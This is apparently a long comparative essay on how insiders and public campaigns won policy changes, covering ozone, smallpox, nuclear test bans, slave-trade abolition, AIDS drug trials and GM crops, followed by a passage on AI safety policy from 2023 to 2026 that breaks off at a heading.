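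Peter Haas used ozone as a test case for his theory of expert networks, described earlier. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) argues that a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials influenced both the American government and DuPont, and that this changed the situation for every other government and company. DuPont's conduct fits his account fairly well. Its scientists modeled the atmosphere in 1986 and recommended a cap on production. In March 1988 an international panel that included one of those scientists reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

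European companies had access to the same research but resisted. Britain's ICI and France's Atochem still sold CFCs for spray cans and faced no lawsuit. Their governments took their side, and Benedick's delegation once came across an official European negotiating instruction typed on Atochem's letterhead. A shared diagnosis seems to have best persuaded companies that had already lost part of the market and expected regulation.

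The treaty became much stronger after 1987, largely through quiet work. In 1979 two major studies had concluded that the United States could cut its CFC use by at most 25 or 50 percent, regardless of cost. The protocol set up panels to review the evidence regularly, and the technology panel repeatedly found that countries could go further and faster. *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, by Edward Parson in Issues in Science and Technology, explains why this panel succeeded when the earlier studies had not. Most of its members came from companies that used CFCs and urgently needed alternatives. They could recognize each other's exaggerations, and because they had different products to sell, they had reason to point them out. The organizers at first kept out the CFC producers, whom negotiators did not trust.

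Parson's explanation depends on the order of events. The panel started work after governments had already agreed to cut CFCs by half. When companies thought they could still block new controls, they did not take part seriously, and the reports were weak. His evidence therefore supports expert cooperation more as a way to carry out a decision than as a way to obtain one.

Leaving the technical choices to companies also had a drawback. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) describes how producers pooled their safety tests and raced to sell new chemicals, while industry and officials largely ignored warnings that these chemicals might need regulation too. The new chemicals included the HFCs that the 2020 law now restricts.

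Poorer countries were the last obstacle. Rich countries used more than 80 percent of all CFCs, and an Indian diplomat had told Benedick that ozone was a "rich man's problem" that needed a "rich man's solution." But consumption elsewhere was growing fast enough to undo the treaty. In 1990 governments created the Multilateral Fund, which pays poorer countries the extra cost of switching, and agreed to end CFC production by 2000. Limits on trade with countries outside the treaty gave them another reason to join, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

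Governments have since ended 99 percent of production of the chemicals the treaty controls. The 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to the United Nations weather agency, WMO (2026). If countries keep to their current policies, WMO expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica and by 2040 over most of the world. González and Zaelke (2025), in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*, credit scientists, consumer boycotts, public policy and new technology together. González used to run the treaty's secretariat, so he had little reason to exaggerate the role of the boycotts.

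### Smallpox

The eradication of smallpox is a much clearer case of cooperation without public pressure. In May 1958 the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, came to Minneapolis for the annual meeting of the World Health Organization's (WHO) member countries. Manela notes in *A Pox on Your Narrative* that the Soviet Union had not sent a delegation since the organization's founding ten years earlier. Zhdanov proposed a worldwide campaign to eradicate smallpox, and the meeting agreed after what Bhattacharya and Campani (2020) describe as intense negotiations.

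For several years the campaign was short of money, and the WHO gave priority to malaria, which the United States cared about more. The Americans joined the smallpox effort in 1965. In 1967, when the disease still infected at least ten million people a year, the WHO began a stronger program under the American epidemiologist D. A. Henderson. The United States provided much of the funding and the Soviet Union most of the vaccine, according to Bunk, a history website. Doctors found the last natural case in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO certified eradication in 1980.

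No mass movement called for this cooperation. CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication* argues that the rivals could work together because the WHO acted as a go-between, eradication served each superpower's own interests, and health experts could work fairly independently of politics. Those interests included prestige. Reinhardt, in *The End of a Global Pox*, describes the American role as an exercise of Cold War power, and Science History Institute's *Political Ills* argues that domestic concerns drove both countries' work against disease. Competition between the governments created some of the urgency that might otherwise have had to come from a public campaign.

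Smallpox was also unusually easy to eradicate. It infects only humans, so it could not survive in animals and return. Nearly everyone who caught it developed an unmistakable rash, and people did not carry the virus for years without symptoms. The vaccine could withstand tropical heat, and one dose protected people for years. Health workers could stop the virus from spreading without vaccinating everybody, by finding each outbreak, isolating the patients and vaccinating the people around them.

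The campaign also paid for itself, and no industry lost anything when smallpox disappeared. The WHO's official history, *Smallpox and Its Eradication* (1988), puts foreign aid for the program at about $98 million over 13 years. The United States had been spending more than that in a single year to protect itself from smallpox, although the disease no longer occurred there.

Some of the people who received the vaccine objected. Bunk describes negotiations with emirs in northern Nigeria and villagers in northern India, and the historian Paul Greenough has documented cases of vaccinators in South Asia breaking into homes and using force. The governments had agreed to the campaign, but the villagers hadn't and had little say in how it was run.

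The success against smallpox can also mislead. CSIS counts seven attempts to eradicate a human disease, and only this one has succeeded. The WHO also led the malaria campaign, which had strong American support and confident experts. It failed partly because mosquitoes became resistant to the insecticide DDT, and the WHO gave up on worldwide eradication in 1969. These failures of quiet cooperation, unlike most, are on record, and they suggest that the nature of the disease mattered more than the method of cooperation.

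### Fallout

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped radioactive ash on people in the Marshall Islands and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. More than 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against nuclear weapons. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists, and campaign groups formed in Britain and the United States.

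In December 1958, a group of scientists and residents in St. Louis began asking families to send in baby teeth, which it used to track fallout in children's bodies. Strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, behaves like calcium, so it passes from grass to cows to milk and then into children's bones and teeth. The group eventually collected about 300,000 teeth. In November 1961, the physician Louise Reiss reported in *Science* that strontium-90 in the teeth had risen as testing increased. The same month, tens of thousands of American women joined a one-day strike against testing.

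Scientists from both sides of the Cold War were also talking in private. At the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 in a Nova Scotia village of that name, they met as individuals, without reporters, to discuss nuclear weapons. They spent much of their time on verification. Monitoring stations can detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from far away, but a small underground one can look like an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, which the Soviets regarded as spying. In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting in London proposed placing sealed, automatic earthquake detectors on each other's territory, and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev adopted the idea in December.

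Private talks could also go badly wrong. Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year because he believed American negotiators had privately said that this would be enough. The Americans denied saying so and asked for eight or more. Negotiations for a complete ban on testing never recovered from this misunderstanding.

Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who had helped found the main American campaign against testing, visited Khrushchev in April 1963 and found him angry about it. Cousins reported this to President Kennedy and urged him to make a bold gesture. In June, Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech and announced new talks in Moscow. Negotiators from the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took less than two weeks that July to agree on a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. Cousins then helped run a publicity campaign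 for the treaty. Letters to Congress were at first heavily against it, but by September about 80 percent of Americans supported it, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the movement against the bomb, argues in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997) that protest made the treaty possible. Some insiders agreed. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, mainly credited the women's movement, Cousins's organization and Pauling with persuading the president. Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), gives more weight to the contacts between scientists, which provided technical ideas and a route to Soviet leaders that protesters didn't have. Other historians emphasize the fright both leaders got from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and Khrushchev's quarrel with China.

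The terms of the treaty suggest that these explanations are compatible. The public feared fallout, and the treaty stopped the tests that caused it. It also covered only the tests that each side could detect without inspectors. The arms race continued, and the United States exploded more nuclear devices after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground, where few people noticed. With the fallout gone, the movement shrank, and nobody put comparable pressure on governments to ban underground tests too.

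### The freeze and the 1987 missile treaty

Mass protest returned in the early 1980s. In the United States, the nuclear freeze campaign asked both superpowers to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. Up to a million people rallied in New York in June 1982. That autumn, voters backed a freeze in most of the states that held a referendum, and the House passed a freeze resolution in 1983. In October 1983, perhaps three million people marched in western Europe against new American missiles.

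The freeze campaign failed by its own measure. The superpowers did not freeze their nuclear arsenals, the missiles the marchers opposed arrived on schedule, Soviet negotiators walked out, and in 1984 Reagan won 49 states against an opponent who supported the freeze. Yet in December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which led to the destruction of 2,692 missiles, including those the marchers had opposed.

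In *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), Wittner credits the movement with pushing Reagan to soften his language and to offer, in 1981, to cancel the new missiles if the Soviets scrapped theirs. Some of Reagan's officials liked this offer because they expected Moscow to refuse it. When Gorbachev accepted its main terms, Reagan could hardly withdraw his own proposal. Wittner also finds the movement's ideas in Gorbachev's speeches. He has been a peace activist, but much of his evidence comes from government archives.

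Evangelista's explanation is again about scientists with access. In 1986, NRDC, the group that had sued over CFCs, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put American earthquake detectors near the main Soviet test site. The arrangement showed that Moscow could accept foreign monitors. Gorbachev had refused to sign a missile treaty unless Reagan limited his planned missile defense system. Soviet and American scientists argued that the system would be easy to defeat and not worth holding up a treaty for. The physicist Andrei Sakharov said so at a forum in Moscow in February 1987, and Gorbachev dropped the condition two weeks later.

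Those who credit the leaders can point out that the protests peaked in 1983 but there was no progress until 1985, when Gorbachev, who wanted to spend less on weapons, took power. Paul Lettow, in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005), shows that Reagan had wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons long before the freeze campaign. Others say the Soviets gave way because the West deployed its missiles despite the protests, in which case the treaty came about only because the protesters failed to stop the deployment.

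Evangelista's evidence is the most specific because he traces a particular idea from a particular scientist to a decision. It explains how Gorbachev removed an obstacle but doesn't explain why he wanted a treaty. The change of leader best explains the timing. The movement's clearest contribution is the 1981 offer, if Wittner is right about why Reagan made it.

### Four features compared

| | Montreal Protocol | Smallpox | 1963 test ban | 1987 missile treaty |
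|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parties | 24 countries at first, later all | Nearly all countries, two main donors | Three at first | Two |
| Cost of compliance | Small for buyers, profitable for some producers | Less than continued vaccination | Small, since tests could continue underground | Small share of each arsenal |
| Ease of verification | Fairly easy, with few producers | Easy, because cases were visible | Easy for the tests it banned | Hard without inspectors on site |
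| Organized opposition | Strong until 1986 | Almost none, apart from local resistance | Weapons scientists, some generals and senators | Some American conservatives |

Whether a country gains by staying out of a joint effort may matter more than how many countries must take part. The missile treaty needed two governments and took six years, while the smallpox campaign needed nearly all of them. A country that refused to fight smallpox kept the disease, and one that rejected the Montreal Protocol faced limits on trade. France and China lost little by refusing to sign the test ban, and France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

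The need for public pressure matches organized opposition more closely than any other feature of these cases. Smallpox eradication had almost no organized opponents, and officials managed it without a public pressure campaign. The chemical industry and the weapons laboratories both had powerful friends in government, and in both cases officials who wanted an agreement could point to an angry public, a court or Congress. Four successful cases can't establish a rule, but the pattern also fits the failure of the 2010 American climate bill, which faced strong opponents and had little organized support in the states.

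The complete test ban is a useful comparison because it failed in the same year that the partial ban succeeded, with the same governments, protesters and scientists involved. A complete ban was harder to verify, and the weapons laboratories fought it harder because they had much more to lose. A complete ban treaty did not open for signature until 1996. The US Senate rejected it three years later, and it has still not come into force.

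## Slave-trade abolition, AIDS treatment and genetically modified crops

The campaigns against the British slave trade, for faster access to AIDS drugs and against genetically modified (GM) crops all changed policy. People remember them mainly for their petitions and protests, but each also relied on decisions that officials, lawyers or companies made out of public view.

### From mass petitions to a war measure

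In May 1787, twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee in London to end the British slave trade, which was carrying tens of thousands of enslaved Africans across the Atlantic every year. One member, Thomas Clarkson, toured the country collecting evidence and recruiting supporters. William Wilberforce spoke for the cause in the House of Commons at the request of his friend William Pitt, the prime minister, according to UK Parliament's *Wilberforce makes the case*. The campaign therefore had a powerful insider before it had a mass following.

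In 1788 more than 100,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade. Parliament responded with an act limiting how many captives a ship could carry, but in 1791 the Commons rejected abolition by 163 votes to 88. In 1792 about 400,000 people signed 519 petitions. The National Library of Scotland notes that 185 of these came from Scotland, where hardly anyone could vote. The Commons then voted to end the trade gradually, but the unelected House of Lords began hearing its own evidence, and the measure did not become law.

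The French Revolution then made popular support a liability. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue had risen in 1791, Britain went to war with France in 1793, and the government restricted public meetings. HistoryNet quotes an earl who attacked abolition by asking whether it meant anything more or less than "liberty and equality". The London committee did not meet for seven years from 1797. By 1805 abolition bills had failed 11 times in 15 years, according to UK Parliament's *Parliament abolishes the slave trade*.

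In his thesis, *The mobilisation of public opinion against the slave trade and slavery* (1998), Mark Jones used the committee's minutes to reconstruct what it did next. In March 1805 it planned a public meeting but dropped the idea within two weeks. Jones thinks its members feared that opponents would again call them Jacobins, after the French revolutionaries. Instead, they sent Clarkson out to find witnesses. He reported that earlier supporters were as keen as ever but that people between 18 and 25 knew very little about the subject. They had been children when their parents signed the petitions.

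James Stephen, a maritime lawyer and Wilberforce's brother-in-law, found a way around the opposition. He had just published a book about how neutral ships, mostly American, kept the trade of French and Spanish colonies going despite the Royal Navy. He proposed a bill to stop British subjects from supplying slaves to foreign colonies. The bill would look like a measure of economic warfare, and British planters had little reason to defend a business that provided their competitors with labor.

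The attorney general introduced the Foreign Slave Trade Bill in the spring of 1806 as a government measure, and Wilberforce's group pretended to take little interest in it. Meanwhile the committee asked selected supporters to press their members of Parliament to attend abolition debates. Each was to write separately, as if unprompted. The bill's opponents understood its scope only by the third reading, when it passed the Commons by 35 votes to 13, and the Lords approved it by 43 to 18. The bill ended between two-thirds and three-quarters of the British slave trade, according to Discovering Bristol's *The final years of campaigning*.

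After that the abolitionists could work in the open. In June 1806 the Commons voted 114 to 15 for a motion for total abolition moved by Charles James Fox, one of the government's leading ministers. Fox told the House that if he had achieved nothing else in a career of more than thirty years, he would retire satisfied (African Business, *Slavery British MPs in their own words*, 2011). In that autumn's general election, some candidates promised to support abolition. The prime minister, Lord Grenville, introduced the final bill in the Lords, where it won its main vote by 100 to 34. The Commons then backed it by 283 to 16.

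Historians disagree about how much the public contributed to these last stages. Seymour Drescher argues that popular feeling revived by itself and helped the bills through. Jones answers that the committee organized most of what looked spontaneous, and that a real outcry in the spring of 1806 would have alerted the slave traders. The committee's minutes support Jones's account of what it intended. But Manchester merchants petitioned against the foreign bill, and more than 2,000 townspeople quickly signed a petition for it, so some popular support for abolition remained.

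The early petitions won a majority in the Commons, where members had at least some voters to think of, and made abolition a permanent part of parliamentary business, but they had little influence over the Lords. Stephen's bill passed the Lords because it came from the government and seemed to be about the war, but it left the trade to Britain's own colonies legal. To end that trade, the abolitionists needed an open vote. By then the remaining trade was much smaller, and the cause was no longer associated with France, since Napoleon had restored slavery in the French colonies in 1802. It is unknown whether Fox and Grenville would have cared enough to risk the bill without the public agitation of their younger years.

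The sponsors of the 1806 act also went beyond ordinary discretion by concealing what their bill would do, and Jones thinks they fooled friendly members as well as hostile ones. Few people now would object, because the sponsors were trying to stop the slave trade. But a lobbyist for the slave traders could have used the same method, and the case for open lawmaking rests on not knowing in advance who will use concealment.

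### ACT UP and the drug trials

In the mid-1980s AIDS killed nearly everyone who developed it, and patients could legally get almost no treatment for HIV, the virus that causes it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required a drug to pass three rounds of human trials, which typically took six to eight years. Patients smuggled drugs from Mexico or bought them through semi-legal "buyers clubs". *Impure Science* (1996), by the sociologist Steven Epstein, describes what these patients and their friends did next.

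The AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP) began in New York in March 1987. On October 11, 1988, more than 1,000 protesters besieged the FDA's headquarters outside Washington, and police arrested about 175 of them. Later that month the agency published faster procedures for drugs against deadly diseases. The protesters deserve only part of the credit for this change, because the Reagan administration disliked regulation and had been preparing it since the summer.

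Access to unproven drugs outside trials was a harder problem. Ellen Cooper, who ran the FDA's division for antiviral drugs, argued that if patients could easily get an unproven drug, few would join the trials needed to find out whether it worked. Activists called restricting access for this reason coercion. Martin Delaney, a San Francisco business consultant who had founded the group Project Inform, made a better argument. He told a meeting of infectious disease specialists in 1988 that the restrictions were already ruining the trials. He said patients lied or paid bribes to get in, and once enrolled they shared pills so that everyone would get some of the real drug, or left when they learned they were on a placebo. He argued that if patients could get the drug some other way, those who still volunteered would follow the rules.

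ACT UP members in New York had proposed a scheme called "parallel track", which would give an experimental drug free to people who could not join its trial while the trial went on. In June 1989 Anthony Fauci, the head of the government's AIDS research program, endorsed it, saying it was no longer necessary "to hold a gun to their heads". The first drug on parallel track, ddI, eventually reached about 16,000 people outside the trials.

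Delaney's argument worked because it was about the quality of the data, which researchers cared about. To make arguments like that, activists had to learn a great deal of medicine. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film at Harvard and was writing film scripts, stayed up one night listing the words he didn't understand. His list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other members. Brenda Lein of San Francisco read a foot-high stack of papers about ten times before she understood it. Douglas Richman, a virologist, recalled that he would have punished a medical student for the errors in Harrington's first lecture, but he came to see Harrington as an important contributor.

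From late 1989 activists attended the meetings of the AIDS Clinical Trials Group, the government's network for testing treatments. They were unwelcome at first, but within months they had a vote on every committee. They pushed for trials that accepted women, drug users and people already taking other medicines, since doctors would be prescribing to such patients anyway. Epstein's *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (1995) describes protest and study as serving different purposes. Large demonstrations, including another of more than 1,000 people at the National Institutes of Health in 1990, made officials pay attention, but activists needed technical knowledge to explain what was wrong with a trial's entry criteria. Those on the committees had that knowledge, and researchers knew they might organize more protests. They could also discourage patients from enrolling, which gave them bargaining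 power that most outsiders lack.

Access to officials changed the activists who had it. Harrington later said that after testifying to a federal committee in 1989 they were "sort of inside/outside" and had lost a certain innocence. Others in ACT UP resented a small group, mostly white, middle-class men, who spent their time with officials. One activist who later went to medical school admitted that she had represented activists rather than everyone with AIDS. In 1992 Harrington and others from the treatment committee left to form the Treatment Action Group (TAG). Sarah Schulman, a member of ACT UP who wrote a history of it, considers the split the start of its decline, according to a review published by Schneps Media.

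TAG continued to protest. In February 1992 police arrested several of its members at the offices of the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, according to Treatment Action Group's *Once We Were Warriors*, and over the following year the group lobbied for a law to reorganize federal AIDS research. Epstein found little or no evidence that officials had co-opted the insiders in any basic way, but he found that the insiders had come to trust controlled trials much more.

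### Second thoughts about speed

The activists who had campaigned for quicker drug approval had reason to change their minds. In 1992 the FDA introduced "accelerated approval", which let companies sell a drug before proving that it helped patients live longer or stay healthier. A company could instead show that the drug improved a laboratory measure, usually the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, as long as it promised to finish the proof later. By December 1993 Harrington wrote in *The Crisis in Clinical AIDS Research* that the activists' hard-won victories had created new problems.

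Harrington's *Access versus Answers* (1996) gives the details. Hoffmann-La Roche's drug ddC won accelerated approval for use with AZT, the first licensed AIDS drug, on very little evidence. Roche never ran the follow-up studies it had promised, and in 1993 a government trial found that the combination did no better than AZT alone in patients who had already taken AZT. Another large trial cast doubt on whether a rise in CD4 cells predicted longer life. Harrington came to think that a much bigger trial of ddI at the start would have answered in six months a question that took three years to settle.

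Trial size mattered to him because a small drug trial, like a small survey experiment, can miss a real effect. Suppose a new drug cuts the share of patients who die within six months from 10 percent to 7 percent. With 150 patients in each group, researchers would expect 15 deaths in one and 10 or 11 in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. Small trials get a drug to market sooner, but doctors may never learn whether to prescribe it.

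By 1994 the approval process had become strange. At a hearing on the drug d4T, the chair of the FDA's advisory committee asked whether evidence was required. The official in charge of antiviral drugs said no, and she then asked whether evidence was allowed.

That June, TAG and three other groups wrote to the FDA commissioner about saquinavir, the first of a promising new class of drugs, the protease inhibitors. Roche planned to seek accelerated approval although fewer than 300 people had taken the drug, none for as long as six months. The groups asked the FDA not to invite the application yet. Roche faxed the letter to scores of AIDS organizations, and many activists were furious that people with AIDS were asking the government to slow down. At a two-day hearing in September, speaker after speaker denounced TAG, which Harrington says was then the most unpopular AIDS organization in the country.

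Saquinavir received accelerated approval in December 1995 despite the letter, but Roche doubled one of its main trials from 1,500 to 3,000 patients. Abbott, which was developing a rival drug called ritonavir, adopted a trial design that TAG had proposed, in which patients took whatever older drugs they liked plus either ritonavir or a placebo. In early 1996 Abbott announced that ritonavir had halved the risk of death over six months in people with advanced AIDS. American AIDS deaths fell by nearly half between 1996 and 1997 as combinations with protease inhibitors spread.

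Harrington was one of TAG's leaders, so his verdict of "at least a qualified success" is not neutral. Chemists in company laboratories created the new drugs, which were so much better than the old ones that even mediocre trials would probably have shown the difference before long. TAG's members can more safely claim that doctors knew how well ritonavir worked when they began prescribing it, which had not been true of ddC.

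### Europe's halt on genetically modified crops

In *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010), the sociologist Rachel Schurman and the political scientist William Munro compared the movement against GM crops in different parts of the world. They trace it to a small network of critics who had been studying biotechnology since the 1970s and 1980s, long before GM foods were on sale. In their account, these activists did well in western Europe largely because the food business there was vulnerable to pressure, as a few supermarket chains sold most of the food and competed for shoppers' trust.

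British shoppers were willing to buy GM food at first. From 1996 two supermarket chains sold a clearly labeled tomato paste made from GM tomatoes, and it sold well. In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef, after years of official assurances that beef was safe. That autumn the first American GM soybeans arrived. They made up about 2 percent of the American harvest, and exporters had mixed them with the rest, so shoppers could not avoid them. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth campaigned against the imports, and newspapers took up the phrase "Frankenstein food". The frozen-food chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own products in 1998, and within about a year its larger competitors had done the same.

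The political result was a quiet halt to new GM approvals in the European Union. The European Commission had approved a GM maize in 1997 over the objections of most member governments, some of which then banned it at home. After 1998 governments stopped agreeing to new approvals. In June 1999 five of them, including France and Italy, declared that they would block any more until the EU had rules for labeling GM food and tracing it through the supply chain. The EU never passed a law imposing the halt; officials left applications undecided. The halt ended in May 2004, when the Commission approved a type of sweet corn under the new rules.

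This was a clear success for the campaigners, who got labels that gave shoppers a choice. EU farmers still grow very little GM produce, nearly all of it one kind of maize in Spain. Schurman and Munro also credit the movement with effects outside Europe, such as Monsanto's decision in 2004 to shelve a GM wheat that American and Canadian farmers feared they could not export. But the success has a large gap, because European livestock eat millions of tons of imported GM soy every year and their meat and milk need no label.

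Many scientists see a failure because the main fear did not come true. In 2010 the European Commission summarized 130 research projects it had funded over 25 years and concluded that GM crops were not inherently riskier than conventionally bred ones. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (2014), by Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim, pooled 147 studies and found that GM crops had on average reduced chemical pesticide use by 37 percent and raised yields by 22 percent, with larger gains in poorer countries. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that the halt had caused undue delay, although it did not consider whether GM food was safe.

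Some of the evidence favored the critics. Starting in 2000, British researchers tested several herbicide-resistant GM crops in about 60 fields each, growing the GM variety on one half of each field and a conventional variety on the other. In 2003 they reported fewer weeds and insects in the GM beet and oilseed rape, which meant less food for birds, and more in the GM maize. The difference came from the weedkillers that farmers used with each crop, so a single rule for all GM crops could not have accounted for it. In 1999 Greenpeace volunteers, led by the group's British director, had cut down part of a maize field planted for this research program, and a jury later acquitted them.

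### Golden Rice

In 2000 Ingo Potrykus, Peter Beyer and colleagues announced that they had engineered rice to make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization estimates that vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that half of them die within a year of losing their sight. The inventors arranged for poor farmers to get the seed without paying license fees, so the usual complaint about corporate profit was weaker for this rice than for genetically modified soybeans.

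Greenpeace replied in 2001 that the new rice contained so little beta-carotene, at most 1.6 micrograms per gram, that an adult would have to eat about nine kilograms of cooked rice a day to get enough vitamin A. This was a fair objection at the time. In 2005 scientists at the company Syngenta produced a version with up to 37 micrograms per gram, about 23 times as much. By Greenpeace's own method, an adult would then need roughly 400 grams of cooked rice a day, an ordinary amount in much of Asia. Greenpeace continued to oppose the rice, now mainly because GM rice might spread into other fields and because it thought better diets and vitamin capsules were the proper remedy.

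More than 100 Nobel laureates signed a letter in 2016 urging Greenpeace to end its campaign against golden rice. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman had estimated in *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014) that the delay in introducing the rice had caused India to lose at least 1.4 million years of healthy life since 2002. It is doubtful that farmers could have been growing the rice by then, as the estimate assumes, because the better version did not yet exist. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argue in *Disembedding Grain* (2017) that activists were not the main cause of the delay. Protesters destroyed a test plot in the Philippines in 2013, but the larger setback was that the rice yielded less than ordinary varieties in field trials, and breeders had to start again with a different line.

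Potrykus mostly blamed regulation, which he thought had delayed Golden Rice by about ten years. The campaigners share some responsibility, because they had demanded strict rules for every GM crop, whatever its purpose. The Philippines allowed farmers to grow Golden Rice in 2021. In April 2024, after a petition from Greenpeace and a farmers' group, a court there found no scientific consensus that the rice was safe and revoked the permit.

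### Slogans and new evidence

British abolitionists also made predictions that failed. Many believed that once planters could no longer buy captives, they would treat the people they held better and slavery would fade away. Clarkson and others invested in a Sierra Leone company meant to prove that free labor was more profitable. It lost most of its investors' money, and the Crown took over the colony in 1808. These failures did not weaken the demand to end the slave trade, because that demand rested on the wrong done to the captives. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, the leader of PauseAI UK calls abolition a hopeful lesson for his own cause, though no experiment could have overturned the abolitionists' central claim.

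The ACT UP slogan "Drugs into bodies" rested on the belief that the drugs would help. When the trials disappointed, some of the people who had chanted it changed their demands within a few years. They had seats on the committees that received the results, and they or their friends were taking the pills. The change lost them much of their standing in the movement. The activists who denounced the Treatment Action Group (TAG) were also being reasonable, since someone with a few months to live may sensibly prefer a drug that might work to a trial with results due next year.

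The slogan "GM-free" was harder to revise. A shopper in Hamburg lost almost nothing by avoiding GM food, and the children who might have gained from Golden Rice lived elsewhere and were not paying members of Greenpeace. By the time the safety evidence was strong, the slogan also appeared on food packaging, laws had been based on it, and supermarkets had no commercial reason to reconsider. Some individuals did change sides. Mark Lynas, who had helped to destroy GM test crops in the 1990s, apologized for it at a British farming conference in 2013 and said he had not read the science.

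European law has moved more slowly. In December 2025 negotiators for the EU's governments and its parliament agreed to exempt gene-edited plants from most of the GM rules if ordinary breeding could also have produced the changes. Golden Rice carries genes from maize and a soil bacterium, so the exemption would not cover it.

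## What insiders and campaigners have obtained in AI policy, 2023 to 2026

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or loss of human control. Its advocates began to win measures from governments in 2023, mostly by working as insiders, and campaigners have since joined them. Governments have already repealed or postponed some of these measures. The record is short, and it is hard to judge because many of the people who describe it took part and have funders to satisfy.

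| Measure | Main route | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| US company commitments, 2023 | Private talks between the White House and 15 companies | Voluntary from the start |
| US executive order on AI, October 2023 | White House drafting | Revoked January 20, 2025 |
| National AI safety institutes, from November 2023 | Ministers, advisers and summits | Still running, some under new names |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Public legislation with heavy lobbying | In force, with duties for high-risk systems postponed |
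| Defeat of a ban on state AI laws, July 2025 | Open letters, lobbying and a Senate vote | Ban defeated, but the White House still wants one |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | State legislature, after a veto of a stronger bill | Took effect in January 2026 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | A draft that a chief executive sent to other companies | Voluntary, with first deadlines on December 31, 2026 |

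### The executive order and the institutes

In July 2023 President Biden's staff persuaded seven leading AI companies to accept voluntary safety commitments, and eight more followed in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The commitments included letting outside experts help test models before release. In October Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to report the training of any model above a set size and hand over their safety test results. The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the government power over industry for national defense.

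Transformer counts the order among the results of the inside approach, and officials did write it in private. But there was also public pressure in 2023. In March, thousands of people signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training more powerful systems for six months. No laboratory paused. The letter also asked governments to track very capable systems, which is roughly what the reporting rule did. Nobody has shown whether the letter influenced the officials who wrote the rule.

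President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never finished it. The HFC cut survived a hostile administration because Congress had made it mandatory, whereas a new president can cancel an executive order with a signature. Frances Lee's argument about presidents also applies, since the public associated the order with Biden and the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal it.

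The institutes have lasted better. Britain set up the first in November 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park. Ian Hogarth, the investor who led the team that became the institute, had published an essay in the Financial Times that April calling for a slowdown in the race to build "God-like AI". The government appointed him two months later, so a public essay may have helped him get a job inside government. According to Transformer, the institute recruited leading technical staff from AI companies to test models, and other countries set up similar bodies.

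In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both kept testing models. They probably survived because even a government that cares little about losing control of AI wants to know whether a model can help with a cyberattack.

According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration had 28 signatories and concentrated on safety, while the declaration from the 2026 AI summit in New Delhi stressed "industry-led voluntary measures". The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists "the rejection of global governance" among the subjects of the American delegation's remarks. Advisers who work through international forums can do little to change the American position.

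### The European law

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act included no specific rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. The European Parliament added some in 2023. That November, the governments of France, Germany and Italy tried to replace them with codes of conduct. France and Germany each had a promising young company building such models at the time. The final law kept binding rules for these models.

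Transformer credits safety advocates inside the regulatory bodies with the law's requirements for transparency and for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. A co-founder of CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, is an insider but considers the Parliament decisive. Both may be right, since members of a parliament often vote on text that others drafted. Historians can at least check the Parliament's part, because the votes and drafts are public.

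Industry then won a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies published an open letter asking for a two-year pause in the law's main duties. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and from August 2027 to August 2028 for others. The companies used a public letter as well as ordinary lobbying, so the delay isn't a clear example of quiet business power.

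The amendment did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect these models and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

### A ban on state laws, and a state law

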